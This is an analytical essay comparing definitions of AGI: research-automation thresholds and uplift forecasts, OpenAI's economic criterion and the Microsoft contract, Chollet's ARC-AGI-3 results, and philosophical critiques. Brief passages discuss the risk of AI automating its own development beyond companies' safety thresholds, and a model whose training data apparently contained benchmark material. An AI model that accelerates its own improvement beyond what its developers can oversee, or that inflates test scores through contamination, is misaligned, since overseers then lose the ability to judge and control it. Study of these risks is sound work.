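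Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains that AI improves through more computing power and better software, and researchers supply only the software. If each normally contributes half of progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress also depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the software speedup needed, she estimates that labour would have to increase by 4x to 9x. She then raises her estimate to about 10x, because faster researchers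 also use up the easy ideas faster.

Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. However, the agreement depends heavily on assuming equal weights. If labour had a weight of 70 per cent, tripling software progress would take about 5 times the labour, and at 30 per cent it would take 39 times. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 and keeping the equal weights gives only about 3x, so the data would have supported many numbers other than 12x.

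The same conversion reconciles two estimates by Greenblatt. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project cited his private estimate that AI multiplied AI research labour by 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Taking the square root of 1.7 gives a software speedup of about 1.3x, and if software contributes half of progress, overall progress is about 1.15 times as fast. METR's 1.9 was therefore a big surprise to a careful observer, though less so to anyone who had read Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which, according to Mowshowitz, gave a speedup of 1.5x or more six weeks earlier.

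Anthropic's threshold specifies a number and a cause, but it is still unclear whether the company has crossed it, because estimates of the number are uncertain and the best evidence about the cause is secret. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just under the required doubling, but the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

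### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project previously forecast the Automated Coder from the length of tasks AI could complete. It now prefers uplift, because nobody could say what task length would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. Its full model has many parts, but the group has also published a version simple enough to work out by hand.

The simple model tracks uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing, 2x that it adds as much again as a person does alone. If today's uplift is U, the doubling time is d months, and uplift at the Automated Coder is A, the wait in months is:

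d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave median estimates of 2x for current uplift, 5 months for the doubling time, and 20x for the Automated Coder. The extra speed has to double 4.2 times to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months at that rate. The table shows how the wait changes with other starting points and a faster doubling time.

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait if doubling takes 3.5 months | Wait if doubling takes 5 months |
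|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's experiment, low end | 31 months | 44 months |
| 1.2x | METR's experiment, high end | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 9 months | 13 months |
| 12x | Anthropic's staff, November 2026 | 3 months | 4 months |

The Automated Coder would be expected in about 9 months based on the April survey and the faster doubling, or in 44 months based on the low end of METR's experiment and the slower doubling. Two forecasters could agree on the definition, the model and exponential growth, yet differ by about three years because they disagree about the present.

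The forecast is most sensitive to errors in measured uplift when uplift is low. An experiment with a few dozen programmers makes it almost impossible to tell 1.04x from 1.2x, yet at a doubling time of 5 months the difference moves the forecast date by nearly a year. The definition of the Automated Coder matters less, since the full model puts it at 32x in the median case, and using this instead of 20x delays the date by only three and a half months.

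Exaggeration by staff also does limited damage if it is consistent. If employees always report four times as much extra speed as they really get, the true figure is two doublings behind the reported one, a lag of 7 to 10 months, but the growth rate is the same. The AI Futures Project uses this argument to defend the surveys as evidence of a trend, even if the reported level is wrong.

METR's complaint about uncalibrated answers applies to the growth in uplift as well as to its level. Going from 1.25x to 4x in seven months means that the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. All of these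 estimates depend on the first survey's 0.25, which a little optimism could easily distort. If the true uplift had been 1.1x at the start, the uncorrected doubling time would be 1.4 months, and if it had been 1.5x, 2.7 months.

Steady exponential growth in the uplift from AI may be more plausible than it looks. Suppose that AI does part of an engineer's job instantly and is useless for the rest. A 2x uplift in speed then means that AI does half of the job, and 20x means 95 per cent. As the extra speed doubles repeatedly, taking the uplift from 2x to 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x, AI's share of the job rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and 94. Each doubling requires AI to take over less of the job than the one before. However, the tasks that remain are the hardest for AI, and OpenAI expects them to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

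If uplift at Anthropic really were 12x, as in the bottom row of the table, and the model were right, the company would be three or four months from preferring its AI to all of its software engineers. At OpenAI, agents were failing at three-quarters of one important type of coding task as recently as October. Anthropic may be ahead, but a gap that large more likely means that its staff overestimate their speed or are reporting on something broader and vaguer than coding.

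### A narrow threshold

AI research happens almost entirely in text, code and numbers, so a system could automate it without meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI. It would not have to meet Amodei's either, because AI research draws mainly on programming, mathematics and engineering, which are only some of the fields he names.

A system could also reach Legg's "minimal AGI" without being able to do AI research, since most people cannot do it either. Such a system might contribute nothing to its own improvement. Reaching one threshold therefore does not guarantee reaching the other, and a forecaster who treats research automation as a synonym for AGI is also predicting that automated researchers would soon supply any missing abilities.

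This criterion is also harder for outsiders to check than the others. Anyone with access to a model can look for a human ability that it lacks, and mathematicians outside OpenAI and Anthropic could examine the proofs that those companies' systems produced. But only people inside a company can see how fast its research is moving, and the company has reasons both to overstate the speed, to impress investors, and to understate it, to keep regulators calm and delay the safety measures that a threshold would trigger. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories publish standard indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development, which would help if independent auditors could check them.

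The biggest practical difficulty is that the threshold comes at the end of a gradual process. Anthropic's models may already be improving at twice the old rate, while people still choose the research questions and correct agents' mistakes. At that pace, a government that thinks it has four years' worth of AI progress in which to prepare has two years, and it would lose most of that time if it waited for a company to announce that AI research was fully automated. The rise in uplift from 2x to 4x is a more useful warning than the date on which the last human researcher becomes unnecessary.

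## Two rival definitions: valuable work and efficient learning

AI researchers make up a tiny part of the workforce, so AI could take over their work and leave most other jobs as they are. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI in terms of the whole economy, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (the economic criterion). François Chollet, who created a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, judges a system by how efficiently it picks up new skills and gives it little credit for the skills it already has.

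### The case for measuring work

The economic criterion concerns the effect of AI that most people would notice first. Many people would change careers if a machine could do their job, but not if it merely acquired a sense of rhythm. Wages also provide weights that no AI researcher chose, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors had to choose the weights in their test themselves. If employers spend ten times as much on accountants as on translators, accountancy counts for ten times as much as translation.

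Even people who accept the idea word it slightly differently. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, has "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". A payroll program is automated but hardly autonomous, since someone has to enter the hours. Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition for their RAND report but require performance "at or above human level", so a system only has to match people. They also prioritize measurable performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals, so a system that needed a manager to assign it every task could meet their definition but not the charter's.

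### The Microsoft agreement

For several years, Microsoft had a large contract with OpenAI under which it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collects the companies' successive statements and points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the charter's definition.

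According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, the companies' 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant can check a profit figure, but profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. Apple earns roughly $100 billion a year, mostly by selling phones, while a system that outperformed people at most work might never earn that much if competitors sold equally good ones and drove the price down. The reported test also depended on a system's ability to generate profits, so OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued about whether it had been met long before any money came in. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, while Microsoft would have benefited from a delay.

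In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

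Two months later the companies removed the trigger. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20 per cent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

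Microsoft and OpenAI, with a great deal of money at stake, tried a profit figure and then a panel, and ended up with calendar dates. A workable definition may still be possible. Microsoft's stated reason was that both sides wanted more predictability, and an event that might happen next year or never is hard to plan around however well it is defined. But switching to dates removed the only strong pressure on OpenAI to be precise. Siegler (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when reporters asked in September whether the company was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

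### Tests built from paid work

Several groups have tested AI on the kind of work people pay for. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and graders compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, uses 240 complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

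In the first results, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional in just under half of the tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Both figures are more than a year old and do not show how current systems perform. The gap still matters because a GDPval task comes with its instructions and files ready, whereas a freelancer has to produce everything the client ordered, often in several formats. A test made of well-specified pieces of jobs can therefore make AI look much closer to doing whole jobs.

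OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AGI Society lists the company's own, newer scores for it: 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests the use of ordinary computer programs), 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores measure how much of each test the model passed, which does not establish how much of the economy's work it can do. A system that passes 59 per cent of the questions on a test might be able to do nearly all of some jobs and almost none of others.

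TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports mixed independent results from the firm Artificial Analysis. Astra gained around 80 Elo points on long-horizon knowledge work but lost about as many on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. Elo is a rating system from chess that turns head-to-head results into points. Under its formula, these changes mean that judges would prefer the new model's work in about 61 per cent of comparisons on the first test and about 39 per cent on the second. Such ratings compare models with one another, so even a large gain would not show that a model outperforms people, as the charter requires.

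### "Most" and "valuable"

What counts as valuable work changes over time, partly because of machines. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. A modern fleet of self-steering tractors and combine harvesters would outperform them at most of what they did, but nobody would call the fleet AGI.

Prices make this problem worse. Suppose that employers spend $60 billion a year on work that a new AI can do and $40 billion on work that it can't, so the AI does most of the work by value. If it then cuts the cost of its part by 90 per cent and the amount of work stays the same, that part is worth $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13 per cent. The AI no longer does most economically valuable work, even though it has got no worse. As AI makes work cheaper, the work it still can't do becomes a larger share of total spending, so the threshold may recede as systems approach it. Economic statisticians deal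 with a similar problem in measuring inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. A forecaster could likewise fix the list of jobs and wages as of 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter.

The charter does not specify whether physical work counts, which could determine whether a system qualifies as AGI. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37 per cent of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. An AI without a body that outperformed people in all of them would still fall short of "most" work, whether measured by jobs or wages. If only work at a computer counted, the same AI would outperform people at all the work that counts.

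"Economically valuable" also leaves out unpaid work, such as a parent caring for a child at home, even though the same work counts when a nanny does it.

Despite these problems, the economic criterion captures competence at ordinary work, which the three main definitions mostly miss. Artificial Analysis found, for example, that Astra had got worse at banking support. Proving theorems and automating AI research don't require a system to deal patiently with someone whose card has stopped working, and a test of human cognitive abilities would split that skill across several categories. But banks employ many people to do this work, so a measure weighted by wages would count it accordingly.

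### Intelligence as efficient learning

A company could meet the economic criterion by buying training data for bookkeeping, then for insurance claims, then for logistics, until its system covered most paid work. It could do this without making the system any better at learning. Chollet would not count this as general intelligence. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it almost without limit by adding data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience.

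Two people may get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after three months of study and the other after ten years. Their marks are equally good evidence that they can speak Spanish, but an employer who needs somebody to learn Portuguese by the summer would care more about how long each of them took to learn Spanish than about the marks.

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, builds its definition of AGI on this idea. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The paper attributes the recent successes of reasoning models to fields where the model already has a lot of knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly, such as mathematics and programming. On this account, "jaggedness" is a misleading name for the unevenness of AI, because its strengths lie where developers have paid for training.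 Chollet and his colleagues add that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. That seems too strong, since doctors reason better about illnesses than about engines, but people can usually make a start on an unfamiliar problem.

The foundation's earlier tests show how developers can raise a model's score by training it for the test. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is different, so memorising answers is useless, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. When ARC Prize checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are the numbers used for the colours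 in the test, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They rely only on ideas the designers expect everyone to have, for example that objects persist and bounce off one another. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help.

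Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The designers made the private games harder and different, so that practice on the public ones would not help much. They also checked that random play would almost never win. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game once without preparation, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten finished.

An AI's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with the people who completed that level. The human baseline, *h*, is the median number of actions those people took. If *a* is the number of actions the AI takes, its score is (*h*/*a*)², with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking longer does not lower the score.

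Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An AI that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent. One that finishes all five but always needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Quick understanding therefore counts for more than persistence, as Chollet's definition would suggest, but an employer might well prefer the AI that finished the game.

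ARC Prize (2026) advertised the test at its March launch with the line "Humans score 100%". This means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the test's design makes a low figure likely, because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level and a game could qualify even if as many as eight in ten testers failed it.

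### From half a per cent to 100

The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for the better of two newer models. Scores then rose very fast. The table combines ARC Prize's published results with those for the most recent models from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). It covers two setups. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the one ARC Prize calls the provider adapter uses the model's own features for keeping track of a long task.

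| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

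Not every model shared in the rise. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 96.5 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on those of ARC-AGI-2.

Astra's efficiency was more surprising than its success. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could win to need many more moves than a person to work out how. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It reduced each game to a compact set of rules, written in a shorthand it invented as it played, and used them to plan. ARC Prize now thinks leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

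### Why Astra has two scores

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 one move at a time and produces private reasoning before each move. The standard setup discards that reasoning after the move, leaving the model only the notes it wrote. The provider adapter preserves the reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. Its engineers found that the model was working out the game again at every turn, and that its oldest moves were no longer available to it once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

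Astra's results suggest that it struggled in the standard setup mainly because it couldn't remember its earlier thoughts. With the adapter, which let it remember them, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5 per cent with low effort and 62.7 per cent with maximum effort.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a chess player who had to hand over to a stranger after every move, with a page of notes, would play worse. Testing with the adapter is therefore closer to the conditions of the human test. The adapter is also a general feature of OpenAI's product and contains no advice about the games, unlike software that researchers write for particular games. A Duke University program of that kind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent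 on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

The standard setup is better for comparing models. Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW points out that these scores come from different setups. On the standard setup, the increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, which no model has yet done.

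### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it held that position after Astra's result, with Knoop writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The definition covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games test a narrow sample of skills. The games' rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal that the player can reach. Someone learning to run a restaurant has none of these advantages. No game requires the player to learn a language or to keep improving at something over several months.

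Specialised systems can also do well. Entrants in the foundation's 2026 competition built software for the test and had to run it offline, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. Such a score partly measures the engineers' skill, so ARC Prize keeps these entries separate from its results for general models.

Efficiency is ambiguous too. ARC-AGI-3 measures it in moves, and Astra needs fewer of them than people do, but Astra does much worse if efficiency is measured in money. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. The test does not account for earlier experience, although Chollet's argument started from it. Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and nobody knows how much of its skill at guessing rules comes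 from that.

The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it expects to keep moving. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test the ability to come up with new ideas, which is also on Hassabis's list of missing abilities. Replacing each test as models master it gives researchers a useful target, but it makes Chollet's definition awkward for forecasters. They can predict a score on ARC-AGI-3, but to predict AGI in his sense they would have to predict when nobody can devise another test that people learn quickly and AI does not.

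His criterion does cover how a system handles work that nobody prepared it for. A system could meet the Nobel-level criterion, or automate AI research, with skills that took enormous amounts of training in a few fields. Hassabis requires continual learning, but as one ability among many, and a score for current abilities does not measure how quickly a system learns new ones. That speed would affect how AI spreads through the economy. If developers have to train each skill separately, AI will reach occupations one after another, starting where data is cheap and answers are easy to check. A system that learned a new job as quickly as a new employee could enter hundreds of occupations in the same year, including some that did not exist when its training ended.

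## Doubts that any single threshold is the right one

If Chollet's tests keep changing as AI masters them, AGI in his sense may have no arrival date. Among other critics, some think AI passed the AGI threshold years ago, some think passing it changes little, and some think the term "AGI" has become too vague to use in forecasts.

### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), argued that language models such as ChatGPT were already general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and ability to follow new instructions. The last is the most important to the argument. Engineers built earlier systems for tasks they had chosen in advance, but a user could describe to ChatGPT a task its designers had never imagined, such as finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number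 of letters.

They compare these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run loops and conditional instructions. Later machines were faster and had more memory.

The comparison with general-purpose computers makes language models look more general than they are. A computer is general-purpose, in an exact sense, if it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Nothing similar guaranteed that a 2023 language model could do the tasks it was failing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that such models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that has a measurable result. Yet GPT-4, the leading model of that year, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in Hendrycks's tests.

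Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that he thinks language made the difference because predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters it can do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagreed, saying that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, have read far less and reason better, a standard that people do not meet either.

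In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the case again, this time about newer models. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent AI systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their working definition, according to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. They assume that people have general intelligence, which LeCun denies, and argue that we credit a person with it on much less evidence than sceptics demand from a machine. They also object to sceptics who name a new missing ability after every success, because no result could prove those sceptics wrong.

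Some critics deny that a system is intelligent just because it behaves intelligently. Tech Policy Press traces that inference to functionalism, the theory that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. A reader of Leiter Reports raised the old example of a look-up table that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might say, and so would seem intelligent without thinking. Such a table could not exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The example shows that behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it is no reason to suspect that real models work this way. In any case, employers and generals have to respond to what a system does, whatever is happening inside it.

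The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a better objection by pointing out that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A ten-year-old child has general intelligence, but no government would draw up emergency plans for a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities. Forecasters who say "AGI" usually also have a level of ability in mind.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) sets a level of performance that AGI must reach, which is that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was new, Todd thought AI clearly fell short of this. A common reply was that the raw intelligence was there and just needed the right software around it. Todd answered that some of the gaps looked like gaps in skill, and that building the software was a large part of the challenge. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence,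 Ajeya Cotra likewise rejected the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Newer models have far surpassed the ones Todd and Cotra were judging. Still, the argument that AGI arrived in 2023 is convincing only about the breadth of the models' abilities, and most forecasts concern a level of performance that the models of 2023 had not reached.

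### Why crossing the line might change little

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not think that AGI marks a turning point. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, quotes their view that treating AGI as a milestone for transformative AI is "seductive but misguided". They argue that the threshold is unclear, that nobody can act on it, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years.

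Some critics reject the idea that AGI will be a milestone like the first atomic bomb test. Observers could see that the test had worked, and within a month atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Electric power changed factories more slowly. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. Productivity rose when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant a new building. Computers were also slow to change office work, and offices were still full of typewriters 30 years after ENIAC.

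The argument is strong for jobs and productivity but much weaker for AI research. For AI to speed up its own development, only the company that built it has to adopt it, and that company badly wants it to work. Misuse doesn't require wide adoption either, since a single group could do enormous harm by using AI to make a pathogen. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects.

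Goertzel's remark that the human level is an arbitrary point raises a different doubt, which is that a system might pass through that level without anything special happening to it. An arbitrary point can still matter to people. For example, an employer's choice between AI and a worker changes when AI becomes better value. But this happens at different times for different jobs, so Goertzel's doubt still applies to any single date for the whole range of human abilities.

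### A word that worked from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term "AGI" was once useful but that people should now stop using it. In a 2026 essay, she calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of many related points. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, the differences between definitions didn't matter because they all pointed in roughly the same direction. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

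Directions for a long drive work the same way. A driver leaving Chicago can head for "the Bay Area" for about 2,000 miles, but needs an address near the end because San Francisco and San Jose are almost 50 miles apart.

Toner suggests naming the event one expects to change things, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration. Someone who only means that AI has a long way to go can say "superintelligence", which is also vague but, in her view, still distant enough to be useful.

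This advice would prevent many misunderstandings, but her milestones are not precisely defined either. Companies and forecasters already mean several different things by automated AI research, and "as adaptable as people" needs something like Chollet's tests to be precise. Superintelligence may also not stay distant for long, and one of her readers thought misleading definitions of it were already appearing.

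### A proof that AGI is relative

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar formalizes the complaint about vagueness mathematically. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning from experience and accurately estimating its chance of success.

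His first theorem is that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. Suppose a system succeeds at 99 per cent of writing tasks and 60 per cent of customer-service tasks, and the pass mark is 90 per cent overall. The system passes if writing makes up at least 77 per cent of the work and fails otherwise. The theorem is correct, and it is a good reason to ask which mix of tasks a forecaster has in mind.

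Majumdar's later results do not fully support his claim that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. His proof adds a task that the system fails and gives it a share η of the mix. The system is then certain to lose its status only if η is larger than δ, the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows 5 per cent and the system had no failures before, the new task must make up more than 5 per cent of the mix. A system that already failed 4 per cent of the time would lose its status after a shift of just over 1 per cent. A tiny change therefore matters only to a system that barely met the definition.

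He also concludes that no definition of AGI can be independent of the mix of tasks. But the theorem he relies on shows that a system's lowest possible average score, across all mixes of a fixed list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. A system that is good enough at every task on the list therefore qualifies under any mix. Hassabis's requirement of "all" abilities has this form, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, although Hassabis would still have to supply the list. Another of the proofs, on robustness, works only if the definition allows no failures.

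The most striking claim is that no procedure can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no computer program can examine the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The theorem also rules out a program that could tell from any code whether it will always play legal chess moves, yet people test chess programs by playing against them. Examiners can likewise test whether a system can do a finite list of tasks within a time limit by running the tasks.

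Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" because people give dates without specifying the tasks or how to judge them. That is a fair criticism of an executive who says only "AGI by 2030", but a forecaster can answer it by specifying both.

### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones offers a way to check whether a definition is detailed enough to use in deciding publicly whether a system is AGI. He scores the definition high, partial or low on each of five criteria. He does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose.

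He also used the framework to examine a typical claim that AGI had arrived, namely that AI already outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the loosest type of definition, because that type lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. Hendrycks's definition also compares AI with a well-educated adult but covers ten domains, and the systems did not meet it.

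Aguilera Briones did not score Hassabis's or Amodei's definitions, or the research-automation criterion as worded here. His published rules suggest roughly these results:

| Criterion | What a high score requires | Cognitive | Nobel-level | Research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A test that others can repeat with the same result | partial | partial | partial |
| Breadth | A range of fields fixed in advance, or success at unfamiliar work | partial | partial | low |
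| Autonomy | A clear position on whether the system must work alone | low | high | high |
| Standard | A precise statement of what the system has to match | partial | partial | partial |
| Stability | A threshold fixed beforehand, with a record of changes | partial | partial | partial |

None of the three definitions gets a high score for its test, so competent judges could disagree about whether a system had passed. A single missing ability would show that a system fails Hassabis's definition, but nobody has a complete list of abilities to check. Amodei's "most" and "etc." leave the set of fields open, and "nearly all" AI research could mean 90 per cent or 99 per cent.

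The definitions differ most clearly in the autonomy and breadth they require. Amodei requires a system to finish tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and research automation excludes human help by definition. Hassabis's one-sentence definition leaves open whether a system that needs prompting at every step qualifies. Research automation requires little breadth because it concerns a single field.

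Another judge might change several of these scores. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and concedes that nobody has checked whether independent judges would agree. Some of his high scores are also doubtful. He gives Chollet's definition a high score for its test because anyone can verify a result on the ARC puzzles. But when a model reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize still did not call it AGI. People can agree on a model's result without agreeing on what it means, so the high score fits the benchmark better than the definition.

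Along with the scores, he records who wrote a definition, who decides whether a system meets it and who benefits from that decision. Hassabis and Amodei both lead companies with a stake in the decision, and neither has named an outside judge.

### Choosing a definition by its purpose

The low score for breadth is not a defect if the aim is early warning of rapid progress, because AI could speed up its own development without being good at anything else. Aguilera Briones accepts that the right standard depends on the purpose. People who only want a shared vocabulary can accept some vagueness, forecasters need something with a measurable trend, and a definition that triggers safety measures should err on the side of triggering them too early.

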